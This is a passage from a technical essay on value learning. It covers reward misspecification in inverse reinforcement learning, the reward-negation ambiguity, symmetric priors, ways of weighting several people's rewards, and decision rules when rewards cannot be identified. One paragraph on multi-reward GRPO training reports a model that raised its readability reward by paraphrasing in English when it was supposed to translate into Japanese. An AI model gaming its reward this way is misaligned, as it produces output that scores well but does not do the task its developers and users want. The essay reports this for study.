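Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if every reward function is a candidate, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the learner return a reward function that is nearly unrelated to the true one. The same is true of errors about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate suggest that a smaller set of candidates might avoid the problem, provided it still contains the true reward function.

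Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct tiny biases that lead to large errors, but these biases affect exactly the actions that the learner sees, which they think is unlikely in practice. They also prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the average error in the model of behaviour, if behaviour satisfies a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. They give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. In their experiments, with simulated biases and with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the rewards.

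Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Skalse and Abate point out that when ε is tiny, εR and −εR are very close together, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. They use a STARC distance, which removes differences of scale, so the two count as far apart. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, so the two count as close. If the size of a reward reflects how much is at stake for the person, confusing εR with −εR does little harm. If the size is arbitrary, as it is when a learner can recover only a ranking, a small distance doesn't mean that the error is harmless.

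### Small asymmetries that multiply

A reward function usually has many parts, and a slight lean in each can add up to a strong lean between whole candidates. Suppose a household robot has to put away 100 objects, each of which its owner wants on either the left or the right of a shelf. There are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. If the robot's information is symmetric between left and right for every object separately, they all get the same weight. Suppose instead that left has a probability of 0.51 for each object, independently of the others. The candidate with everything on the left is then

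(0.51 / 0.49)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55

times as probable as the candidate with everything on the right.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. If the owner gets a reward of 1 for each object in the right place, the robot can expect 51 by putting everything on the left. A robot that used equal weights and broke every tie the wrong way would expect 49, so accounting for the asymmetry gains at most 2 out of 100. The factor of 55 hardly affects this gain, because even the most probable candidate has a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁰.

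The lean is nearly irrelevant for one object, but it matters more if the decision depends on all the objects together. Suppose the robot has to choose which side of the shelf to enlarge, based on whether most of the objects belong on the left. The probability that more than 50 of the 100 objects do is 46% with equal weights and 54% with the lean. (The first figure is below 50% because an exact split is possible.) With 10,000 objects, the probabilities that most belong on the left are about 50% and 98%, so the lean almost settles the question.

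All of this assumes that the asymmetries are independent. If one unknown fact about the owner, such as which hand they use, put all the objects on the same side, only two candidates would remain, and their ratio would be 1.04. The robot therefore needs to know how small asymmetries are related before treating many of them as negligible. It would also struggle to detect them, because it would need about 10,000 independent observations just for the gap between a probability of 0.51 and 0.5 to reach two standard errors.

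### Someone who always chooses badly

Some symmetries are so damaging that a slight lean decides everything. Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner h, which is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning and all their biases. For every planner h there is a reversed planner, −h, which does with any reward function what h would do with its negative. So −h acting on −R produces the same behaviour as h acting on R:

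(−h)(−R) = h(−(−R)) = h(R).

Someone who takes the express train may like saving time and choose well, or hate saving time and choose as badly as they can. In the softmax formula for a single journey, the second person has −R and −β in place of R and β. The minus signs cancel, so the formula gives both people the same choice probabilities.

If the learner gives the first reading a probability q, the average reward function is

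qR + (1 − q)(−R) = (2q − 1)R.

At q = 0.5 the expected reward is zero for every action, so booking the right train, booking the wrong one and cancelling the trip are all tied. At q = 0.501 it is 0.002R, which ranks the actions just as R does, and at q = 0.499 it is −0.002R, which reverses the ranking.

Behaviour can never strengthen the lean, because the two readings give every observation the same probability and Bayes' rule therefore leaves q unchanged. Observing new situations doesn't help either, although a new route could distinguish w = 0.2 from w = 0.8. Telling the learner "I want to save time" is also an action, and someone who always chose badly by their own standards would say it too. The statement is evidence only if the learner assumes that people's statements about their wishes are not also reversed.

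D is now 2R, so by the loss bound, a learner that uses q = 0.5 when q should be 0.99 can lose up to 0.49 × 2, or 98%, of the difference between the best and worst actions. A learner with q = 0.501 makes the same choices as one with q = 0.99 if only R matters. But if acting also has a known penalty outside R, the two can behave very differently. The learner with q = 0.501 values a journey worth 10 at only 0.02, so it wouldn't accept a penalty of 1 to arrange it.

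Hardly anyone would put q near 0.5, because we already believe that people usually try to get what they want, and the reversal doesn't preserve that belief even though it preserves their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this belief can't come from observing behaviour alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

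Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, encountered the reversal when they trained a neural network to learn a planner and reward functions together. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, on small grids and measured how much of the maximum reward someone would obtain by planning with the inferred rewards. The average was 86.4% when they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, and 2.6% when they did not.

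With an optimal demonstrator, the second version still predicted more of the actions on new grids than the version that began near optimal (72.4% compared with 63.6%), even though its rewards were nearly useless. Since their score was close to zero and not strongly negative, the network had probably learned an uninformative reward function rather than a fully reversed one.

Shah and colleagues also tried telling the learner what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks, which gave an average of 89.5%. Because this is information about rewards, it can resolve an ambiguity that observing more behaviour can't. The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure whether a system has goals at all. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) is never negative, even for a policy that does worse than chance, unless someone adds a plus or minus sign to show whether the policy beats random behaviour.

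### Can simplicity break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Kolmogorov complexity can't separate the two readings, even though a person who always chooses badly may seem a needlessly complicated hypothesis. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program turns either reading into the other by adding two minus signs, so their complexities differ by no more than a small constant.

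Even a small constant difference in program length affects the weights, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If the minus signs add one bit, the reading without them gets 2/3 of the weight, and if they add ten bits, it gets 99.9%. Either is enough to decide every action. The harder problem is that which reading gets more weight depends on the programming language. The rational planner is shorter in a language with a basic instruction for finding a maximum, but the reversed planner may be shorter if the basic instruction finds a minimum. Engineers often describe people as minimising costs, which is harmless unless a learner then maximises those costs. So the reversal makes no difference to a description of behaviour, but it does matter when a learner acts on the reward function.

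Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument is that some useless readings of a person's behaviour are simple. One combines a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the person in fact does. Specifying either takes little more than describing the behaviour. A reasonable account also has to specify the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what they would pay for chocolate, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes its description longer.

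The conjecture is open to doubt. It requires a reasonable account to be longer than the shortest description of the behaviour, not merely long. If the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour works by representing what they want and how they fall short, the useless readings must contain that program too, and so may be no shorter. A similar argument would apply to physics, where a "law" that simply lists everything that happens could replace laws and initial conditions, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. A defender can answer that the reasonable account must also say which parts of the program are wants and which are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple way to infer this from behaviour.

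This objection weakens the second argument but doesn't affect the reversal. The reversal is only slightly longer or shorter than the right account, however long that account is. Physicists needn't worry about laws with two extra minus signs, because they use the whole theory to make predictions, and the signs cancel. But a value learner discards the planner and maximises the reward function, so one minus sign remains.

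Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help much, because changing a sign takes almost no time. It might help more to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether it called when she expected to win or to lose. But the parts of a human brain aren't labelled, so we would first have to work out which part of the procedure represented winning.

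### Which symmetries remain

When the learner discovers a difference between candidates, it must drop every transformation that doesn't preserve that difference. The remaining symmetries still constrain the prior. Suppose the candidates for speed, low price and comfort each start with a weight of 1/3, and the learner then learns that the person travels with a cushion. Swapping comfort with either of the others no longer preserves what the learner knows, but swapping speed and low price may. If it does, the weights become p, p and 1 − 2p, and symmetry doesn't determine p.

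*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports that coins landed more often on the side that started up, based on 350,757 flips. For someone who hasn't seen which side was up before the flip, exchanging heads and tails still changes nothing, so each has a probability of 1/2. Someone who saw heads up can no longer exchange the outcomes alone, but can still exchange heads and tails both before and after the flip. This implies that a coin starting heads up lands heads as often as a coin starting tails up lands tails. That symmetry is compatible with any frequency, and only the experiment shows that the frequency is above 1/2.

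A near-symmetry guarantees nearly equal weights only if few steps connect the candidates. Suppose no transformation in some basic set changes a candidate's weight by more than 4%. If any of three candidates can be turned into any other in one step, each weight must lie between about 32.5% and 34.2%. But if k steps separate two candidates, their weights can differ by a factor of up to 1.04ᵏ. In the same way, the robot's candidates came to differ by a factor of about 55, because turning "everything on the left" into "everything on the right" takes 100 steps.

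Errors also build up over time. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) considers learners that treat an almost symmetric environment as exactly symmetric by averaging its rewards and dynamics over the group. An error in a single step can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted total. Suppose a robot treats the two sides of a room as mirror images, but each step earns a reward of 0.51 on one side and 0.49 on the other. The averaged reward is wrong by 0.01 per step, and with γ = 0.99, the error in the discounted total can reach 1.

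In all these cases, "nearly" refers to how much the probabilities or rewards change, which can't be judged by counting the facts a transformation preserves. Learning that someone has installed a budgeting app adds one fact to a long list, but it could easily double the odds that they are thrifty. Learning their seat number also adds one fact, but it probably doesn't change those odds. A learner can start with equal weights and treat the app as evidence, but it then needs to estimate how much more often thrifty people install one. An estimate of twice as often gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, while 1.04 times as often gives 0.51 and 0.49.

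## Can fairness justify equal weights where ignorance cannot?

When the candidate reward functions belong to different people, the weights set each person's share of influence, and the case for equal weights can rest on impartiality instead of ignorance. For example, a budgeting app may show that someone is probably thrifty, but that gives us no reason to count their wishes for more or less than anyone else's.

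Suppose Ana and Ben are going on holiday together, and the assistant has to choose one of four destinations for both of them. It already knows what each of them wants:

| | Coast | Lake | Hills | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (R₁) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben (R₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The moral counterpart of a symmetric prior is anonymity, which requires the overall ranking of the options to stay the same if the people exchange reward functions. New evidence about Ana and Ben can't undermine anonymity the way it can undermine a symmetric prior. Someone might still reject anonymity, perhaps because Ana is paying for the trip, but that would be a disagreement about fairness.

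Anonymity alone doesn't require the assistant to add up rewards. Ranking answers by their Borda scores, as the standard method does, treats all annotators alike. Ranking answers by how many majority contests they win does too, and the two rankings can differ. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers get the second ranking if they replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's verdict before fitting a reward function.

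### From anonymity to equal weights

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few other conditions lead to a weighted sum. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state his theorem for a finite set of options and all the lotteries over them. The conditions are:

- each person's preferences, and the overall ranking, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so we can represent each of them by giving every option a number and averaging these numbers over a lottery;
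- if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high overall, and it ranks higher if anyone strictly prefers it;
- for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

The overall value of an option x must then be

V(x) = w₁R₁(x) + … + wₙRₙ(x) + c,

where c is a constant and all the weights are positive. The theorem doesn't make the weights equal. Anonymity does, by an argument much like the one for a finite list of candidates. If Ana's weight were larger than Ben's, an option worth 1 to her and 0 to him would beat an option worth 0 to her and 1 to him. After they exchanged reward functions, it would lose.

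Applying anonymity means comparing what we should do given the actual preferences with what we should do if those preferences were exchanged. Harsanyi's theorem covers only a single set of preferences, and Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected that he was not justified in using a symmetry argument in that setting.

A more serious problem with equal weights is that their result depends on how each person's rewards are scaled. Doubling someone's rewards leaves their preferences unchanged, even between lotteries, but doubles their influence on the sum. With the numbers in the table, equal weights give the four destinations 1, 1.1, 1 and 0, so the assistant picks the lake. If we double Ana's numbers, they give 2, 1.2, 1 and 0, so it picks the coast. We can also turn any positive weights into equal ones by multiplying each reward function by its weight first, so until we have fixed the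 scales, requiring equal weights doesn't rule out any choice of positive weights.

### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Ana's 0.1 for the lake means only that she is indifferent between the lake and a gamble with a 10% chance of the coast and a 90% chance of the city. If she enjoys taking chances, the lake might give her a third of the benefit of the coast, and adding up such numbers across people would then not give their total welfare.

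Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the objection assumes a precise quantity of well-being that exists independently of choices between gambles. She thinks the meaning of "well-being" was somewhat indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi could reasonably make it precise, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that later defenders of Harsanyi pointed out, but he doesn't accept that it settles the dispute.

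Greaves defends only the scale within one person's life. Even if she is right, we still don't know how many of Ana's units equal one of Ben's.

A value learner can easily settle this by accident. If it assumes that β is 1 for everyone, a reward difference of 1 is whatever makes a person choose the better of two options 73% of the time. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth similarly took the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as the unit for everybody. If someone answers questions carelessly, the learner infers small reward differences for them and so gives them little influence, although they may care as much as anyone about the holiday.

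### Equal ranges

Relative utilitarianism scores each person's worst option 0 and their best 1, then adds the scores across people. The table already uses this scale, so the lake wins by 1.1 to 1.

Karni and Weymark derive the rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the lotteries must tie. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a person's preference by the difference between the two lotteries on that person's scale from 0 to 1. In the theorem's formula, a tie means that one person's gain times their weight equals the other's loss times theirs. The gain and the loss are the same size, so the weights must be equal.

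We can follow the argument in the example without adding anything up. Ana loses 1 and Ben gains 1 when the destination changes from the coast to the hills, so these two destinations tie. The lake is better than the hills for Ana and just as good for Ben, so it ranks above the hills and therefore above the coast.

This argument gets equal weights from a single set of preferences, which answers Mongin and d'Aspremont. But it depends on the scale from 0 to 1, and Karni and Weymark say that adopting this scale is a normative judgement. They offer three arguments for it, including its simplicity, and concede that all three are contentious. One objection is that relative utilitarianism treats Ben and Ana as having the same amount at stake, even if Ben hardly cares where they go and Ana has been looking forward to the sea all year. Karni and Weymark accept this implication, following the economist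 Lionel Robbins, who thought that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

### Equal variances

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for equalizing the variances instead. They mostly discuss someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people as well. Their aim is "equal say", meaning that theories someone is equally confident in should have equal influence on what that person does.

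In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.42 for Ana's rewards and 0.5 for Ben's. Dividing each reward function by its standard deviation gives the coast a total of 1/0.42, or about 2.38, and the lake 0.24 + 2, or about 2.24, so the coast now wins. Ana's influence has grown because she values only one destination highly, which makes her rewards less spread out than Ben's.

We could also use other measures of spread. The table shows the scores of the two leading destinations after we divide each person's rewards by various measures.

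| Measure made equal | Coast | Lake | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1.00 | 1.10 | Lake |
| Standard deviation | 2.38 | 2.24 | Coast |
| Average distance from the median | 3.64 | 2.36 | Coast |
| Average gap between two options | 1.94 | 1.69 | Coast |
| Best minus average | 1.38 | 2.14 | Lake |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the last of these because it gives a reward function and its negation different amounts of influence. They reject equal ranges because of cases like Sophie's. She has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. If the ranges are equal, a lie is as bad on the first theory as the difference between those two outcomes is on the second, so Sophie is not allowed to lie to a murderer to save her family.

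They also give two general arguments for variance. The first treats a reward function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A function that gives every option the same number has no influence on any decision, so we can measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest such function. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, it is proportional to the range, and if we add up the differences, it is proportional to the average distance from the median. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

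Their second argument borrows the idea of voting power, and I find it more convincing. Suppose we give Ana a little more influence, knowing nothing about how the rest is divided. The chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between them on her scale. Her gain from a reversal is also proportional to that gap, so her expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The sum of the squared gaps over all pairs is a fixed multiple of the variance, so equal variances give everyone the same expected gain from a little more influence. If we cared only about the chance of changing the decision, we would equalise the average gap instead.

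However, the proof needs assumptions about our ignorance, including that relabelling the options doesn't change the probabilities. So an argument that began with fairness between people relies on a symmetry between options.

### Which options count?

Both kinds of scaling depend on options that nobody will choose. If we take the city off the list, scaling to equal variances gives the coast 2.22 and the lake 2.34, so the lake wins, although neither Ana nor Ben wanted the city. Listing the coast twice, once for each of its two hotels, also makes the lake win, by 2.25 to 2.11, because the near-copy reduces the influence of the person who likes the coast.

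Copies don't affect the range, but extreme options do. Suppose the travel agent adds a desert, worth 0 to Ana and −1 to Ben. Ben's range doubles, so the differences between his other options shrink by half. The coast now beats the lake by 1.5 to 1.1 because of a destination neither of them wants.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that we must accept some dependence of this kind. If preferences are our only evidence, we have to compare both the coast and the lake with other destinations to judge whether Ana prefers the coast to the lake more strongly than Ben prefers the lake to the coast. They weaken the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, one of which forbids this dependence, and show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

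Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no scaling method of this kind avoids the dependence unless one person always gets their way. With the same exception, no such method prevents people from gaining by lying. With equal variances and the original four destinations, Ben can get the lake by pretending to like the city as much as the lake. This makes his rewards less spread out, so the method scales them up, and the lake wins by 2.55 to 2.38.

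We could fix the scales afresh for each decision, using only the options then available, but the choices may go round in a circle. Suppose three friends rank the destinations like this:

- coast, hills, lake;
- hills, lake, coast;
- lake, coast, hills.

When only two destinations are available, each friend's scale gives the higher number to their favourite, so the decision is a majority vote. The lake beats the coast, the hills beat the lake, and the coast beats the hills, each by two votes to one. Resetting the scales for each decision also prevents any decision from counting as more important to one person than to another.

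For these reasons, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to fix the scales once, over all the decisions that might arise. Doing so requires a probability for each set of options, and they propose using the decision-maker's prior. A person may already have one, but an assistant has only the prior its designers give it. The designers would have to decide whether to spread probability evenly over destinations or over hotels, which can change where Ana and Ben go.

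### Combining learned rewards

Developers of language models face the same choice of scale when they train a model on several rewards at once. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and trains the model towards answers with above-average totals. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that the rewards with the highest variance then dominate. When they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, one model raised its readability score by paraphrasing the sentence in English instead of translating it.

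They divide each reward by its standard deviation among the sampled answers before adding the rewards, so multiplying a reward by a constant has no effect. For the model that had stopped writing Japanese, a second language model rated the translations after this training above the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% after ordinary GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scales each reward separately in the same way and reports accuracy gains of up to 6.3% on competition mathematics.

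This is variance normalisation with the scales recalculated for each prompt, so it depends on which answers the model happens to produce. If there are only two answers, any difference between them is rescaled to the same size, so being slightly more readable counts for as much as being far more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also found that weights don't always have their intended effect even after scaling. If one objective is much easier than another, the model may optimize the easy one whatever the weights. It helps to give the easy reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold.

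Results from other teams are less favourable to equal variances. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. With GDPO, the model kept to the limit 98% of the time, but its accuracy was only 13%, compared with 26% before training and 39% when they simply added the rewards. Equal variances alone do not explain the low accuracy, because a simpler method that also scales each reward separately reached 39%. GDPO also rescales the combined signal across many prompts, which may have contributed.

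Their own method reached 42% and almost always kept to the limit. It multiplies each scaled reward by its standard deviation again, so the separate scaling cancels:

wσ × (r − mean) / σ = w(r − mean).

The result is the original weighted sum divided by a common number. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original weighted sum and changes only the common divisor, which it bases on the correlations between rewards. Both methods therefore leave the balance between objectives to whoever sets the weights. In coding tests with models of four sizes, CorrGRPO gave higher average scores than either GRPO or GDPO. These experiments measure task performance, and accuracy and brevity are not owed equal treatment.

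*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) objects to all weighted sums, because several slightly positive rewards can hide one that is unacceptably low. It recommends counting further improvements less once a reward is satisfactory. This is sensible for objectives such as safety and politeness, but applying it to people can violate Harsanyi's second condition. Suppose only Ana is affected, and she prefers an even chance of 0 or 1 to a certain 0.4. If we take square roots before averaging, the gamble scores 0.5 and the certain option 0.63, so we would choose the certain option against her preference.

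### People with strong preferences

When the rewards do come from different people, pooling their comparisons can give them unequal influence even if each person answers the same number of questions. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers a population in which some people slightly prefer an answer to its alternative and others strongly oppose it. Suppose 70% of people give the answer a reward of 1, 30% give it −4, and everyone gives the alternative 0. The average reward for the answer is −0.5. But under the softmax formula with β = 1, the first group chooses the answer 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so the answer wins about 52% of all comparisons. The standard method therefore gives it a positive reward, and would do so even if the second group's reward were −1,000.

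They also prove that, when the differences between answers are normally distributed, the standard method in effect weights each person by how variable their choices are, so someone who is nearly undecided counts the most and someone who is almost certain counts for almost nothing.

Their alternative, the sign estimator, uses only the majority's choice in each comparison. It recovers the ranking by average reward if people's reward functions are spread symmetrically around the average. In tests with simulated people modelled on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It doesn't help in the example, where the spread isn't symmetric and the majority still chooses the answer with the negative average.

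Whether the standard method makes a mistake here depends on the scale used to compare people. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi in support of maximising average reward, and they set the scale by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Under relative utilitarianism with only these two options, everyone's range would be 1, so the answer would win by 0.7 to 0.3 and the result they regard as an error would be correct.

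### People and parts of a person

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention an objection to their own principle, which is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. The same is true of the conflicting strands of one person's values. Ana might want both rest and adventure, and the assistant might give adventure 30% of the weight. If she would have wanted more, the assistant wrongs Ana, not her wish for adventure. How much each strand should count is a fact about her, like w in the journey planner, and the assistant can try to learn it from what she chooses and says.

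Impartiality gives a reason to treat Ana and Ben symmetrically that no discovery about their tastes can remove, and in this respect the moral argument is stronger than the argument from ignorance. But their choices don't reveal a common scale, or which holidays should count in setting one. Someone has to decide both, and in this example that decision determines whether they go to the coast or the lake.

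## What can a value learner do when symmetry leaves the weights open?

An assistant that can't derive its weights from symmetry may not need to get them exactly right. Suppose it serves one person again, so that the weights are probabilities, and w is either 0.8 or 0.2. One assistant starts with a 50% probability that w = 0.8, and another starts with 1%. Under softmax choice with β = 0.2, each trip on the express train multiplies the odds on w = 0.8 by 3.3, and each trip by coach divides them by 3.3. After 15 train trips and 5 coach trips, the odds are about 160,000 times what they were. The first assistant then gives w = 0.8 a probability of 99.999%, and the second gives it 99.9%.

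Their odds still differ by a factor of 99, as they did at the start, but this no longer matters because both assistants are nearly certain. This requires that the candidates predict different behaviour, that the choice model is about right, and that neither assistant starts with a probability of zero on the true candidate, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Data don't change the prior's relative weights within a feasible set, which economists call an identified set. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) describes how the posterior concentrates around the set as data accumulate, while its shape inside the set still depends on the prior, however large the sample.

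Even then, the decision may not depend on the prior. In an earlier example, two decisions narrowed w to between 1/3 and 3/4. If a new ferry saves 10 minutes, every candidate in that range favours booking it when it costs less than $5, and none does when it costs more than $30. The assistant needs to weight the candidates only when the price is in between.

Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa developed a general version of this check, which *SVARs with breaks* (2024) applies to economic models. The method keeps a single prior for what the data can determine, tries every possible prior within the feasible set, and reports the range of posterior averages. With enough data, that range approaches the full width of the set. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applied the method to a model of the oil market and found that the prior hardly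 affected conclusions about oil supply shocks. The paper also mentions applications in which much of the apparent information had come from the prior.

### Environments and questions that separate the candidates

Suppose someone takes two trains to work, changing at a station with a good bakery. Under R₁, getting to work is worth 10 and the bakery nothing. Under R₂, getting to work is worth 4 and the bakery 6. If we ignore discounting, the journey is worth 10 under both. Both candidates therefore predict the same choices between travelling and staying at home, and years of records of those choices leave their weights unchanged.

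Then a direct train opens. It misses the bakery, but its speed is worth an extra 2, so the new journey is worth 12 under R₁ and 6 under R₂. The assistant should book it if the probability of R₁ is above 2/3. On the first morning, that probability is still the prior. But if the person chooses for themselves, their choice now helps distinguish R₁ from R₂. With β = 0.2, they take the direct train with probability 60% under R₁ and 31% under R₂, so seeing them take it nearly doubles the odds of R₁.

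Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, say the basic difficulty of the field is to "disentangle immediate rewards from future rewards". Observing a softmax chooser in one environment with one discount factor isn't enough. They prove that if we also observe it with a different discount factor, or in an environment where actions lead to sufficiently different places, we can recover the reward function up to a constant.

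In the city with 100 junctions and three exits from each, one environment supplied 200 independent numbers for 300 unknown rewards. If the council reroutes the streets, the person's new policy supplies another 200. The combined 400 are enough only if the new routes differ from the old ones in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient test for this.

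The result about new routes assumes that reward depends only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, potential shaping can't be detected in any environment with the same discount factor, though it doesn't affect which policy is best. The result also assumes that the person wants the same things in both environments, which is doubtful if the second is a city they moved to after having children.

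In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that a better experiment would. Observing optimal behaviour never reveals the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, and it never rules out that the person is indifferent to everything. They prove that if the learner can choose where each action leads, a small number of environments, growing only logarithmically, is enough to remove the remaining ambiguity.

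Repeated halving helps explain why so few can be enough. If the person never chooses wrongly and w is between 1/3 and 3/4, the assistant can keep offering journeys worth taking only if w is above the midpoint of the remaining range. Either response halves the range, so after five offers it is about 0.013 wide. Halving the range of r instead would also work, so here the choice between w and r affects only the speed of learning.

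In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner chooses each environment based on what it has already seen, for example to find out which squares of a maze are goals and which are lava. A journey planner can't redesign the railway, so it has to rely on making offers and asking questions.

Some questions reduce uncertainty without improving any decision. Brown and colleagues compared their method for choosing a robot's questions with an earlier one, in which the robot asks for help wherever it is least sure what the person would do. In one small grid, the robot began with the same question under both methods. Under the earlier method, it then asked about another square near some blue ones, although it could not avoid blue from that side of the grid whatever the answer was. Under the new method, it asked about a square next to a yellow one, where the answer could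 change its route.

The prior still affects when such a learner stops asking questions. Suppose the current policy would be disastrous under one candidate, and that candidate has 4% of the posterior. The 95th percentile of the possible losses can then be small, so the learner may stop. A prior that gave the candidate slightly more weight would have kept it asking. Questions also cannot help the learner distinguish a reward function from its negation if it allows for people who always choose badly.

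### Best case, worst case and average

Sometimes the learner has to act before it can find out more. Suppose it has two candidates and three possible actions:

| Action | Reward under R₁ | Reward under R₂ | Average reward | Regret under R₁ | Regret under R₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| b | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| c | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

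Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward function from the feasible set and do whatever is best under it. Here they would choose a or b, depending on which candidate they pick, and never c. This works well if they pick the right candidate, but the evidence doesn't make that likely.

Average-case methods weight the candidates. With equal weights, the learner chooses a, whose average reward is 5, compared with 4.5 for c. More generally, a is best if the probability of R₁ is above 4/9, b is best if it is below 2/7, and c is best in between.

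Under minimax regret, a worst-case rule, the learner chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that action is c, with a regret of at most 5, compared with up to 6 for a and 10 for b. By choosing c, the learner gives up half a point of average reward.

Choosing by minimax regret is close to using a prior, even though the learner sets no weights. If the learner may choose at random, it can do better than always picking c by picking a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3, which limits the expected regret to 3.33 under either candidate. This mixture is also optimal for a learner that gives R₁ a probability of 4/9, because a and c then tie for best. With finitely many candidates and actions, the best random mixture is always optimal under some prior. The rewards in the table determine that prior, without any evidence about the person.

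The rule's choice can also depend on options that the learner would never take. Suppose we add an action d, worth 14 under R₁ and −10 under R₂. The best reward under R₁ is now 14, so the largest regret rises to 9 for c but stays at 6 for a. The learner rejects d, whose largest regret is 16, but switches from c to a even though the rewards from a and c have not changed. A defender can say that choosing c now gives up more if R₁ is correct, but that is an odd reason to prefer a.

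*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) combines the average and the worst case. The decision-maker uses probabilities for whatever the data can settle and the worst case for the rest, which avoids weights that no evidence could revise. Suppose the records leave a 70% probability that the feasible set runs from w = 1/3 to 3/4, and a 30% probability that it stops at 1/2. A ferry that saves 10 minutes for $10 changes the reward by 20w − 10. Booking it can lose up to 3.33 in either case. Declining it can lose up to 5 in the first case and nothing in the second, or 3.5 on average, so the assistant books because its average worst-case loss is smaller. If new records lowered the 70% to 60%, declining would lose only 3 on average, and the assistant would decline.

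### Worst cases need a scale

Worst-case rules have one advantage over equal weights. The largest regret in a set doesn't depend on how we measure lengths within the set, so it is the same whether we label the candidates by w or by r. But the largest regret does depend on how large the rewards can be.

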